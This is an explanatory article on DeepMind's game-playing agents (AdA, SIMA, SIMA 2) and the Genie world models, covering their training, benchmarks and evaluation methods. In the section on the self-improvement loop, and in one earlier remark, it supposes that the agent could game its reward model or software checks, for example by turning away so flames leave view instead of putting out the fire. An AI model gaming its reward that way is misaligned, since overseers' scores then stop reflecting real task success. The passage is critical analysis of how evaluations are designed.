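Bauer and colleagues trained seven sizes of AdA, with Transformers of between 6 million and 265 million parameters. For the same number of training steps, larger networks did better, particularly on harder tasks and when they had more trials. For the same total computation, however, performance peaked at about 57 million parameters. That amount of computation allowed the smallest model to train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion. The team thinks its software ran the large models inefficiently. When the researchers counted only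 the computation used to update the weights, larger models did better, though by a smaller margin.

A longer memory helped even when a shorter one could already hold the whole episode, and it still helped when total computation was held equal. The number of trials in training also mattered. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after thirteen trials, but agents trained on up to 24, with a memory four times as long, kept adapting for more than 30 minutes.

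Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised test scores, and the larger of two networks gained more. The variety of tasks may matter more than their number. When every task took place in one empty room, performance fell for networks with more than 42 million parameters. With a pool of the same size spread across 4,000 different worlds, performance kept rising up to at least 75 million parameters. The agents in the two pools had different teachers, so the worlds may not explain the whole difference.

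### How far "human speed" goes

Before AdA could adapt to new games within minutes, it trained for 100 billion steps in the same simulator, which would take about 420 years to play at normal speed. This doesn't include the teacher's training. The human players had 23 practice tasks, along with a lifetime of experience with objects. That experience wasn't specific to XLand, and much of it would be just as useful in a different game.

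All of AdA's tests took place in XLand 2.0. AdA receives its goal as six numbers that encode a relation, two objects and whether to negate the relation, so nobody can give it a goal that doesn't fit this format. The comparison with human players supports the claim that, after vast training on one family of games, an agent can learn the rules of a new game in that family about as quickly as a person with brief training. That claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

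AdA's learning is also limited to a single episode. Its memory then resets, and it loses the goal and anything it learned about the game.

### Cheaper worlds and recorded experience

Few researchers could repeat an experiment of this size. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) offers an open alternative that needs less computing power, with millions of tasks in grid worlds inspired by XLand. Its baseline agent follows the main principles of AdA's training but uses a simple recurrent network, which researchers can replace with newer designs. The grid worlds run so fast that the baseline trained for a trillion steps, ten times AdA's total. Training AdA for that long would not be feasible, according to the paper. This makes meta-reinforcement learning much easier to study, but success in a grid world doesn't test whether AdA's results in three dimensions would hold up elsewhere.

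Another line of work trains on recorded experience, so the network doesn't have to learn everything through its own trial and error. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a Transformer on other agents' learning histories, so that it reproduces their improvement as well as their final skill. Researchers extended it to several kinds of task, but it remained limited on tasks it had not seen. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) scaled up an alternative, the Decision Pre-Trained Transformer, which learns to predict good actions from a record of earlier interactions. They trained one agent on hundreds of varied tasks and report that it clearly outperformed the earlier approach on held-out tasks, both when it gathered its own experience and when it worked from existing records. AdA had far more tasks, 25 billion, but they all came from a single generator.

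## SIMA: following written instructions in commercial 3D games

XLand's agents and AdA received their goals as numerical codes and played only in simulators that DeepMind had built for them. In March 2024 Google DeepMind announced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which takes its goals as English sentences and acts in commercial video games (SIMA Team, 2024, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*). The team's long-term aim was an agent that could do whatever a person can do in any simulated 3D world. The 2024 agent was far from that aim, since it took only short commands such as "climb the ladder" and often failed to carry them out. Google DeepMind (2026) has since moved on to a more capable successor, SIMA 2.

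### Games made for people

DeepMind worked with eight studios to train and test SIMA on nine commercial games, and also used four research environments. The player explores planets and flies a spaceship in No Man's Sky, and controls a goat in Goat Simulator 3. In Construction Lab, one of the research environments, an agent builds sculptures out of blocks.

*Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents* (Marino, 2024), a talk by a member of the SIMA Team, explains the choice of games. Projects of the mid-2010s tended to use either many different-looking games in which the task was always to win, or many tasks in worlds that all looked alike. The second description also fits XLand, with its coloured objects. The SIMA Team wanted both the games and the tasks to vary, so it looked for open 3D worlds with a lot to do, preferably ones that people find interesting and that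 don't centre on violence.

SIMA receives the picture on the screen and an instruction, and it acts by pressing keys and moving the mouse. It has no access to a game's source code. Unlike AlphaZero's board games, all of SIMA's games have the same kind of input and output, so one network can at least attempt any of them. The drawback is that SIMA has to work out from pixels information the game's software already has, such as where the nearest tree is.

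### Learning from recorded play

SIMA learned by behavioural cloning from recordings of people playing. The recordings included the images on screen, the players' keyboard and mouse inputs, and sentences describing what the players were doing. DeepMind collected the sentences in two ways. Some people played freely, then watched their own recordings and wrote down instructions that would have led to the same actions. Others worked in pairs and shared one view of the game, with a "setter" giving instructions and a "solver" carrying them out.

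Natural, varied play is easier to label afterwards, but *SIMA 2* (2025) points out that such labels have no causal link to what the player intended. Suppose a player walking to a ruin picks a mushroom on the way. The label "pick up the mushroom" accurately describes one moment of the clip, but the player spent most of it heading for the ruin, so a network that copies the clip may learn to head for ruins when asked for mushrooms. When a setter gives an instruction and a solver then carries it out, the instruction causes the action.

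A cloned agent needs only examples of people doing the task, so neither kind of recording requires a reward or a simulator like XLand's that can check the goal. This allowed DeepMind to use commercial games and ordinary English, but it also meant that SIMA could not discover better ways to play through trial and error.

SIMA's network includes two models pretrained on other data. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* gives their sizes as 400 million parameters for SPARC, which processes single images, and 1.1 billion for Phenaki, which processes video. According to *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* (2024), SPARC learned to match whole images with whole captions and to group image patches by their similarity to individual words. The grouping should help when an instruction names one object in a crowded scene. Phenaki learned to predict the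 next frames of a video. The SIMA Team trained both further on its game recordings.

Newly trained parts of the network combine the pictures with the instruction and a memory of earlier steps. A Transformer-XL provides the memory, as in AdA. The policy then outputs a sequence of eight keyboard-and-mouse actions. During training, the network also learned to predict whether it had reached the goal.

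A cloned agent can do quite well at copying people while paying little attention to its instruction. If most recorded players chop wood when they stand near a tree, chopping is a good guess whatever the sentence is. To counter this, SIMA uses classifier-free guidance, a technique that researchers first developed for image generators. The network scores the possible actions twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

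π′ = π(image, instruction) + λ · [π(image, instruction) − π(image, no instruction)]

π stands for the raw scores, before the network turns them into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the instruction is "go to the spaceship" and the agent can only walk to the ship or chop a tree. With the instruction, walking scores 2.0 and chopping scores 1.5. Without it, walking scores 1.0 and chopping scores 2.5. If λ is 1, the corrected scores are 3.0 for walking and 0.5 for chopping, which raises the probability of walking from about 62% to 92%.

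The team tested this in three research environments. SIMA did noticeably worse without guidance, but still much better than an agent with no language input.

### Judging success without a score

Behavioural cloning let the SIMA Team train the agent without checking whether it achieved any goals, but testing it required such checks. No Man's Sky has no variable that records whether the player followed an instruction. The team used three kinds of check.

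In Playhouse, WorldLab and Construction Lab, which DeepMind developed, software can read the true state of the world. To judge whether an agent has followed the instruction "lift the green cube", it can look up the cube's position. This ground-truth check is accurate and automatic, but commercial games rarely expose the information it needs.

Commercial games print a lot of text on the screen, and in No Man's Sky and Valheim the team used optical character recognition (OCR) to read it. OCR can detect that the player has collected an item or entered a certain area, and the team sometimes combined it with a check on which keys the agent pressed. The method takes few resources, but it covers only events that the game displays as text. It can also count accidental successes, since the right words need to appear only once. DeepMind later made the tests stricter, including by requiring the text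 to stay on screen for several seconds in many tasks, and SIMA's scores fell. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a completion rate of 31% on the stricter tests.

For the remaining tasks, people judged whether the agent had succeeded. The team chose these tasks by listing common English verbs and adding others that came up during play. Human raters can assess almost anything, including "build a nice camp", but they cost far more than software and don't always agree.

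### From "get raspberries" to a verdict

One test instruction was "get raspberries", which suits Valheim, a survival game about Vikings. Marino breaks each task down into a starting state, an instruction and a success criterion. The starting state is a saved game, which here might place the character in a meadow with a raspberry bush some distance to the left. The task counts as completed when OCR detects the word "raspberries" on the screen.

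SIMA's text encoder converts the instruction into numbers, SPARC does the same for the current picture, and Phenaki does so for the recent frames. In recordings paired with instructions about raspberries, players would have turned towards a certain kind of bush and walked up to it. The network therefore gives high scores to turning left, and guidance raises them further above the scores for what players usually do in a meadow. The first eight actions might be a few mouse movements to the left, followed by holding down W to walk forward. SIMA then takes in the new pictures and chooses again. When the bush was close and near the middle of the screen, recorded players tended to press E, the key for picking things up, so SIMA presses it too. Valheim displays the name of the item, and the software reads it and counts the task as completed.

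Each attempt is scored as a success or a failure, so SIMA gets no credit for walking to the bush if it presses E one step too early. But an agent that picks every bush it comes across would pass without understanding the instruction. To find out how much of SIMA's score could come from behaviour like that, the team trained another agent that never received any instructions.

### Scores by game and by skill

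The main tests covered 1,485 tasks in seven environments. Three were the research environments with ground-truth checks, and the other four were No Man's Sky, Valheim, Satisfactory and Goat Simulator 3. The tasks included "jump", "go to your ship" and "cut the potato".

SIMA did better in Playhouse and WorldLab than in the commercial games, but it scored lower in Construction Lab, which was also purpose-built. In Goat Simulator 3 it completed 40% of the tasks, according to *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Success also varied between skills, even closely related ones such as different kinds of movement. Marino hypothesized that SIMA struggled most with tasks that needed precise control.

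The SIMA Team compared SIMA with experienced human players on a subset of the No Man's Sky tasks. The players succeeded on 60% of them, SIMA on 34%, and the agent without language on 11%. The 11% is a useful baseline because it shows what an agent can score just by doing things that players commonly do. SIMA covered 23 of the 49 percentage points between that baseline and the human result, a little under half.

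Experts completed only 60% of the tasks. The team took this as a sign that the tasks were hard, but the test conditions may also have contributed. In the later tests for *SIMA 2*, people often ran out of time, and some of those tasks lasted only three seconds. If the 2024 tests had similar limits, the 60% figure understates what the players knew how to do.

### Does training on other games help?

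AlphaZero could not transfer anything it learned in one game to another. To test whether SIMA could, the team trained a specialist agent for each environment, using the same pretrained encoders but only that environment's recordings. It then expressed every other agent's score as a percentage of the specialist's and averaged the results, weighting each environment equally. The values below are approximate figures from Google DeepMind's description of its results chart.

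| Agent | Average score relative to the specialist |
|---|---|
| SIMA, trained on many environments | about 165% |
| Specialist, trained on the test environment only | 100% |
| Agent trained on all environments except the test one | about 90% |
| Agent without language | just above 30% |

The SIMA Team reports that SIMA outperformed the specialists by 67% on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every environment, so training on recordings from other games helped. Pretraining also helped, since an agent whose vision was trained from scratch did worse overall.

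Unlike AlphaZero, though, these specialists were weak players. SIMA completed only about a third of the No Man's Sky tasks in the human comparison, and the specialist it beat did worse. A 67% improvement could mean going from 20% of tasks to 33%. The specialists also had much less data to learn from than SIMA. DeepMind had so few recordings of Goat Simulator 3 that it tried to keep that specialist from overfitting, or learning the recordings too closely, by testing it at intervals and keeping the best version, which had trained for 400,000 steps, a third as long as SIMA. The comparison shows that data from other games helps when data from the target game is scarce, but a specialist with plenty of recordings might well have beaten SIMA.

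The 90% figure is more striking because it comes from testing agents on environments they hadn't trained on. The team trained seven agents, each on all but one of the seven environments, and tested each agent on the one left out. Google DeepMind called this a test on an "unseen game", but the average includes the three research environments as well as the four commercial games. Each of these agents was also trained only once, compared with three times for SIMA, and how well they generalised varied between environments.

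Basic navigation, such as following the instruction "go down the hill", carried over to new environments. Agents could also grab an object by its colour, partly because a colour such as red looks much the same everywhere and partly because most games use the left mouse button to grab or interact with things. Much of the transfer therefore depends on conventions that games share. A game with unusual controls would remove that advantage, and SIMA's training did not prepare it to work out new controls by experiment, the way AdA worked out hidden rules.

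Still, habits alone can't explain the result, and the agents in unseen environments were evidently using the instructions. The agent without language could use the same conventions, but it scored about a third as much as those agents. Google DeepMind describes its behaviour as appropriate but aimless. For example, it might gather resources, as players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere.

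### Ten seconds at a time

The SIMA Team limited most instructions to tasks that take about ten seconds of play, because short skills are easier to reuse in other games. This left the planning to the user. Google DeepMind wanted future agents to handle requests such as "Find resources and build a camp", but with the 2024 agent, someone had to break that request into steps and enter them one by one. The team suggested that a language model could do this instead, which would put the long-term goal in a separate system.

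SIMA fits Drexler's idea of a service even better than the XLand agent does. It accepts a much wider range of requests, but it works on each for only a few seconds.

SIMA took instructions in free-form English, but it could follow a narrower range of requests than that suggests. Its image and video encoders were pretrained on large outside datasets, but its text encoder was trained from scratch, so it learned only the vocabulary in the labels on its training recordings. If those labels included "chop down the tree" but never "fell" or "oak", SIMA could not have interpreted "fell the oak". It also could not take a sketch or a picture as an instruction.

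SIMA also could not produce text, so it could not ask which of two houses the user meant, report that it was stuck, or reason in words before acting. *SIMA 2* later acknowledged that the agent was often brittle when it met new situations or instructions. This brittleness is easier to reconcile with the 90% result given how weak the specialists were.

In May 2024 Marino compared SIMA with language models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era and thought that agents able to do any task in any simulated 3D world might be only "a handful of innovations away". The team built SIMA 2 around one of Google's Gemini models, which already had the vocabulary and the ability to reason in words that SIMA lacked.

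## SIMA 2: a Gemini model that plans, talks and acts in games

In November 2025 Google DeepMind announced a successor to SIMA in which a language model plays the games itself. *SIMA 2* describes how the SIMA Team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family, to play 3D games from the screen. The result is a vision-language-action model, meaning one pretrained on text and images and then trained to output actions. Google DeepMind offered it only as a research preview to a small group of academics and game developers.

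### How a language model presses keys

Like its predecessor, SIMA 2 interacts with a game through the screen, keyboard and mouse. It receives 720p video frames and keeps a history of recent frames, the user's earlier instructions, and its own earlier replies and reasoning. It can press any of 96 keys, click, and move the mouse in steps of set sizes.

Like other language models, SIMA 2 produces text. The team trained it to write its actions in a fixed format, which ordinary software translates into key presses and mouse movements. The same stream of text can also contain remarks to the user and private reasoning, and the model chooses at each step whether to write an action, a remark or reasoning.

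In one of the team's examples, the user tells the model, "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." The model first writes a note to itself identifying the red house down the street on the right. It then replies to the user and starts writing the actions that take it there. The order matters because a language model bases each new piece of text on everything already in the stream, so the note makes actions that lead to the red house more likely.

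SIMA 2 gets the link between ripe tomatoes and red from Gemini's pretraining. Pretraining also lets it follow instructions in French, German or Mandarin, although all of its gameplay instructions were in English. It can interpret emoji for the same reason, treating an axe followed by a tree as a request to chop down a tree. Users can also draw on a picture of the game to mark a place or an object. In No Man's Sky, a user asked the agent to look at egg-shaped objects and say what they were made of. It walked up to one, read the text on the screen and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon.

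These are individual demonstrations without success rates, so it is unclear how often SIMA 2 misreads a sketch or walks to the wrong house.

### Recordings, invented reasoning and practice

The team trained SIMA 2 in seven commercial games and the three research environments from the 2024 tests. One of the games, Space Engineers, was new to the project. Players take the role of astronauts who mine for resources and build ships and other vehicles.

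Most of the training data was again recordings of people playing, either freely or in setter-solver pairs. The team cut the recordings into short spans, each with one instruction and its frames and actions, and used Gemini models to write some additional labels. This stage was still behavioural cloning. The team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data and found this crucial for preserving the model's ability to reason and hold a conversation.

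People rarely explain their thinking as they play, so the recordings contained no examples of reasoning that leads to an action. The team created such examples, which it calls bridge data, by selecting a relatively small number of good recordings and having Gemini Pro, a larger model, add reasoning and dialogue to them. This text had to fit both the player's actions and what was on the screen at the time.

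The reasoning in the bridge data is therefore a model's guess, made afterwards, at what a player was thinking. The labels on free play have a similar weakness. SIMA 2 writes its reasoning before it acts, so the reasoning can influence the action, but a fluent explanation does not prove that it did. In the tomato example, the inference clearly mattered because nothing else in the instruction identifies the house. But when the agent comments on a routine walk to a tree, the comments may have little effect on how it gets there.

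The team also included bridge data in which the player does nothing after completing a task, to teach the agent to stay still once it has finished. The agent's goals still come from the user, although Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement of *SIMA 2* that the agent can "think about its goals".

The last stage was reinforcement learning, which the first SIMA did not have. Each task had a starting state, an instruction and a function that checked the outcome. To collect tasks, the team placed people in random game states and asked them to suggest things to do. It also ran the checking functions over its existing recordings to find moments when players had completed something, and paired each moment with a nearby game state. For example, if a recording shows a player crafting a stone axe, the agent can start close to that point and earn a reward for crafting one itself. The team removed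 tasks that people could not finish within a time limit. Other tasks rewarded the agent for correctly answering questions about a screenshot.

As in XLand, every practice task needed an automatic check. For a request like "build a nice camp", the agent could therefore practise only the parts that software can detect.

### Results in the games it trained on

Particle.news' *DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2, a Gemini-Powered Agent* reports an average success rate of about 65% for SIMA 2, against 31% for the first SIMA on the same tests. The SIMA 2 paper shows the averages only as bars on a chart, but its description of the success rate as effectively doubled fits those figures.

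The improvement was about the same whether software or human raters (five per video) judged the result. Software checks also supplied the reward during training, so the agent could have learned to trigger them without doing what a person would recognise as the task. If that explained most of the gain, the human raters should have seen a smaller one.

Gemini may account for only part of SIMA 2's improvement over the first SIMA. SIMA 2 was also trained with bridge data, reinforcement learning and recordings from an additional game, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these changes.

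The team also compared SIMA 2 with experienced players who had helped to record its training data, and reports that the agent nearly matched them in many games. However, the players had to work within the agent's short time limits. They often ran out of time because they were not paying attention at the start, the connection lagged, or they could not operate the controls fast enough. They did better when the team removed the limits. Some of SIMA 2's closeness to human performance therefore comes from being ready to act at once, rather than from understanding the game.

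SIMA 2 came closest to the human players at interaction, such as using a machine or talking to a character, and at handling objects. It was weaker at gathering resources, which includes mining and fishing, and at combat, which includes hunting. To hunt a deer in Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer runs, the chase requires split-second decisions and some luck. A language model's training may well cover the fact that deer can smell hunters, but this does not help it aim. Combat was hard for people too, and their scores in this category rose substantially without the time limits.

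### Games it had never played

The tests in familiar games began from saved states that were not in the training data, but the menus, maps and items were the same as in training. For a harder test, the team kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of both the recordings and the reinforcement learning. In ASKA, players build a Viking village. For Minecraft, the team used MineDojo, a research version with ready-made tasks, and chose 50 tasks in combat, harvesting and crafting, each with 15 starting configurations.

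SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points in each game. In ASKA, the first SIMA could generally do only the most basic things, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. In Minecraft, it completed two of the 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26 types, including collecting coal and fighting zombies. A type can count as completed even if the agent failed in most of that type's configurations, so these counts are not success rates.

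Some press coverage gave much higher scores. The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* reported that SIMA 2 completed 45 to 75% of tasks in the new games and the first SIMA completed 15 to 30%. Those numbers cannot be right for Minecraft, because an agent that only ever completes two of 50 equally weighted task types can score at most 4%.

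For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. On their first attempts, they succeeded on about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and about 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person new to these games.

It also warns against reading too much into a direct comparison between people and agents, because people were more likely to run out of time, while agents tended to explore badly. A person who runs out of time just before finishing gets a zero, as does an agent that searches the wrong area, but a little more time would probably help only the person.

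Counting only first attempts also leaves out how quickly people learn, which is one of their main strengths. An agent that matched people on the first task could still be far behind by the fifth. The team had to limit the comparison this way because a person learns the mechanics and the layout within two or three tasks and is then no longer a beginner. AdA's tests measured this kind of improvement from one attempt to the next. SIMA 2's zero-shot scores don't measure it, and neither do the team's separate self-improvement experiments, which retrained the agent's weights.

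SIMA 2 had never played Minecraft, but Gemini had already learned much of what people write and show about the game online. The team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could use Gemini's knowledge of the game's terms and appearance. The first SIMA lacked that knowledge, and the team suspects that Minecraft's unusually abstract graphics also confused it. Much of the difference between the first SIMA's two task types and SIMA 2's 26 could therefore come from what Gemini already knew about Minecraft, with the movement skills coming from other games.

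ASKA is a better test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game because it only entered early access, a public release before completion, in June 2024. Guides and videos from its first months could still have been in the training data of a 2025 model. ASKA also resembles Valheim, which SIMA 2 had trained on. The two look different and have different menus, but both are Viking survival games that involve gathering resources, crafting and building.

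The Gunk, a story-based game in which the player cleans up a planet with a handheld suction tool, is less like anything SIMA 2 was trained on. With a person giving it instructions, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, after which the team stopped. When the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" appeared on the screen, the agent worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. The first SIMA relied on controls that games have in common, but SIMA 2 can sometimes learn an unfamiliar control if the game explains it in writing. It could also walk to named places in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model.

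### What the training added and what it cost

Gemini already knows a lot about games, but it plays them poorly without gameplay training. The team gave ordinary Gemini models its automatic tests in all ten training environments, after considerable work on the prompts to help them produce valid actions. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks and the much larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, so more general ability did not help much.

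The team concludes that acting in a 3D world is a separate skill that pretraining on text and images does not provide. This conclusion is convincing for the models the team tested, which had to play quickly from pictures alone. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, calls that "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. A newer Gemini model later finished Minecraft, but its agents received text instead of pictures and wrote programs to control their characters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*.

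Training a language model on key presses can also damage its existing abilities. Earlier researchers found that training on actions alone could wipe out a model's ability to hold a conversation. To measure any damage, the SIMA Team gave SIMA 2 three tests unrelated to games and compared its scores with those of the Gemini model it started from.

| Test | Change after training on recordings and bridge data | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
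|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The percentages are relative to the original model's score. If that model had solved 50% of the mathematics problems, the finished agent would solve about 42%. In science, the agent's score was almost a fifth lower than the original model's.

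The team calls this "only a minor regression", which is reasonable for programming but too generous for science. After reinforcement learning, the loss in programming doubled and the loss in science grew, while mathematics partly recovered. The team nevertheless writes that this training caused no significant additional loss. The table has no margins of error, so some of these changes may be noise.

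SIMA 2 kept at least 80% of the original score on every test, which is good compared with a model that can no longer hold a conversation. But the team's claim that an agent can act fluently "without sacrificing the reasoning capabilities of its foundation" is too strong, because its own results show a limited loss. It is unclear how much this loss matters for play. Finding a campfire in a game doesn't require competition mathematics, but a drop in mathematics and science may go along with a drop in the ability to plan, which none of the three tests measures directly.

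### A second Gemini for planning

SIMA 2 uses Flash-Lite because a game keeps running while the model chooses an action, and a larger model would respond too slowly. Gemini Pro reasons better, so the team tried combining it with Flash-Lite.

In this arrangement, Gemini Pro looks at the recent video every few steps and gives SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary language. It also writes a summary of the situation, which it gets as input the next time it runs. This serves as a memory, so a plan can cover a longer period than the video either model can see. Between these calls, SIMA 2 watches the screen and works the controls. A better version of Gemini can also take over the planning without new gameplay training.

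In the team's main demonstration, the user supplied a diagram showing how to build a campfire. The combined agent had to read the diagram, break the job into steps and keep track of which ones it had finished. It said it would first fetch wood and stone, and later selected the campfire in the build menu and placed it.

Another demonstration tested whether the combined agent could keep following an earlier instruction. The user told it to do the opposite of whatever they said from then on. When asked to go right, it went left, and when asked to equip the item with the lowest key number, it chose the one with the highest. SIMA 2 on its own would struggle with this because it generally attends to the immediate instruction. The combined agent also played a guessing game, exploring the world and asking the user questions to find out which object they had in mind.

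The team gives no success rates for the combined agent and doesn't compare it with SIMA 2 alone on a common set of tasks. The demonstrations do show that the longer goal is stored in Gemini Pro's summary, while SIMA 2 carries out one short instruction after another, much as its predecessor did for human users. Together, the two models pursue a goal that would be too long for SIMA 2 by itself.

### Memory, long tasks and precise control

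The team acknowledges that SIMA 2 still has trouble with very long tasks that require it to reason through many steps and verify that it has reached its goal. Its memory is short and its model is small because a longer history or a larger model would make it react too late. A written summary helps only with the events that Gemini Pro included in it. The agent also still has difficulty controlling a keyboard and mouse precisely and reliably understanding complicated 3D scenes.

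SIMA 2 was still the latest version in August 2026, when *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described Google DeepMind's research in games. The SIMA entry on Google DeepMind's website still links to the November 2025 announcement. The lab has since released Genie 4, a newer generator of interactive worlds. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, the lab expects such worlds could be used to train agents like SIMA.

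Moufarek and Bolton also describe a research programme in EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one continuous universe since 2003. It targets abilities that SIMA 2 lacks, including memory that extends far beyond a model's context, learning new skills without losing old ones, and planning over weeks, months or years. The work begins in an offline copy of the game.

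## Agents that practise on tasks and worlds made by other models

In SIMA 2's main training, people suggested most of the practice tasks and wrote the code that checked the results. An agent trained this way can practise only in games that someone has prepared for it. The SIMA Team therefore also tested a loop in which other Gemini models set the tasks and judge the attempts.

### The practice loop

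The team describes the loop in *SIMA 2*. One round works as follows:

1. A Gemini model called the task setter writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from the current state of the game.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A separate Gemini model, the reward model, receives the video and the instruction and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
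4. The scored attempt joins a bank of experience, which the team uses to train the next version of the agent.

The reward model scores agents using a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly. For the instruction "Extinguish the campfire", an agent that circles the fire until time runs out might score 20, one that puts it out after some wandering 60, and one that puts it out at once 90. The team adjusted the rubric on a small set of examples until the scores matched people's choices between pairs of recordings.

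The task setter can be more selective than XLand's generator, which sampled tasks at random. The team can change the task setter's prompt to favour certain skills, or include the agent's latest scores so that it sets more practice where the agent is weak. The loop also needs no checking code, so the reward model could score even a task like "build a nice camp", although the score would be only as reliable as the reward model.

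Together, the three models come close to what Colas and colleagues call an autotelic agent, because they produce both their own goals and their own learning signal. SIMA 2 by itself does not, because it again relies on a user's instructions once training ends. People also still write the prompt that specifies which kinds of task the task setter should prefer.

### Learning ASKA from its own attempts

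The team first tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking village game it had kept out of SIMA 2's main training. To measure improvement on the same tasks from round to round, it replaced the task setter with a fixed list that included "Gather the berries", "Go closer to the rain collector" and "Open the workshop hut menu". At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

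The team tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised, so the experiment shows that the agent can learn from its own attempts but not that its skills carry over to other tasks. The comparison with humans is also weak because the rubric penalises unnecessary actions, so an experienced player who looks around on the way to the berries may lose points despite completing the task.

The second experiment used the whole loop. The team prompted the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance in ASKA, such as gathering, crafting and building. The agent struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite unlike those in SIMA 2's training games. The task setter set tasks that targeted this weakness, and the agent eventually learned to use the menu.

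To test the trained agent, a person gave it instructions that led it through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which players unlock tools and buildings. It got much further than SIMA 2 had without this practice, and it built a shelter within the one-hour test session, which did not include training. Because the person decided what to do next, the test measured the range of the agent's skills more than its ability to plan.

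### One model as both trainer and examiner

In the fixed-list experiment, the reward model both trained the agent and produced the team's reported scores. Suppose it tends to give 60 points whenever the flames disappear from view, even if the agent has only turned its back on the fire. Training would then reinforce turning away, which would raise the agent's score just as learning to put out the fire would. The human scores come from the same model, so they can't reveal such an error.

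One partial check is the comparison with people's preferences that the team made when it wrote the rubric. However, that comparison covered only a small set of recordings, and an agent that trains against the reward model for many rounds may find behaviour that appears in none of them.

The shelter is better evidence because ASKA's own rules determine whether a player can build one, regardless of any flaw in the reward model. But this check applies only to the second experiment, and the team doesn't report how many such sessions it ran.

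The team could have run a stronger check, since it already had software tests for ASKA and human raters for other games. It reports neither kind of result for the agent that learned through the loop, nor any search for behaviour that earns a high score without completing the task. The shelter makes it unlikely that the agent learned only such behaviour, but the size of the improvement on the fixed list depends entirely on the reward model's scores.

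### Worlds without a game engine

ASKA is a finished game that people designed. The team also used Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, to generate worlds. A world model is a network that generates what an agent would see next, given its actions. Google DeepMind (2024) trained the previous version, Genie 2, on a large collection of videos.

An ordinary game engine stores the state of the world, including the position of every object, and draws its pictures from that record. In outline, the two work like this:

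Game engine: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and oₜ = draw(sₜ)

World model: oₜ₊₁ ~ p(o | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the stored state, a is the player's action, o is the picture on the screen, and k is how far back the model's memory goes. The ~ means that the model picks the next picture from a range of likely ones. A game engine that stores a mushroom at certain coordinates will still draw it there an hour later unless something moves it. A world model has to predict the mushroom again from earlier pictures, and it can get this wrong.

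Early generated worlds often failed to stay consistent. In Oasis, a generated imitation of Minecraft from Decart and Etched, looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to replace the whole world with a new one (Willison, 2024). Genie 3 is far more stable. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) claim that its worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, but TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* puts the limit at around a minute, after which the scene quickly becomes chaotic.

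An agent that learns from inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation, according to TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*.

Generated worlds also make success harder to check. Software can't look up stored coordinates in them or rely on finding readable text, so a model or person has to judge the images. If a model does the judging, its errors could combine with those of the world model. For example, if the world model happened to generate a red mushroom in front of an agent wandering at random, the reward model might record a successful search.

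### Practice in cities, tests in the countryside

For the Genie 3 experiment, the team split a set of photorealistic worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved finding and reaching something, such as a lollipop in a candy store in one urban task.

After practice, SIMA 2 scored higher on nearly all urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also scored higher than before on most tasks in natural settings, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not practised in those settings. The team calls this the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside a universal world model.

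This is better evidence of transfer than the fixed list in ASKA, since the agent faced new places and new targets. But navigation was already one of the skills the first SIMA transferred most easily between games. Genie 3 also generated both sets of worlds, so the agent could have benefited from learning that model's quirks. The reward model again supplied the scores, and this time there was no real game whose rules could confirm any of the progress. Human ratings of the countryside videos would have been a simple way to check the scores.

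### Genie 4 and the model that directs the scene

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. While a scene is running, users can type changes such as new weather or another character. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says Gemini works "behind the scenes" to interpret these requests and plan as the world changes. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), a model called Gemini 3.8 Flash watches the scene, breaks a task into steps, checks whether each step has happened and revises the plan if something changes.

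Gemini therefore pursues goals inside the generated scene, but it can also prompt the world model to show something different. SIMA 2 can affect a world only by pressing keys and moving the mouse.

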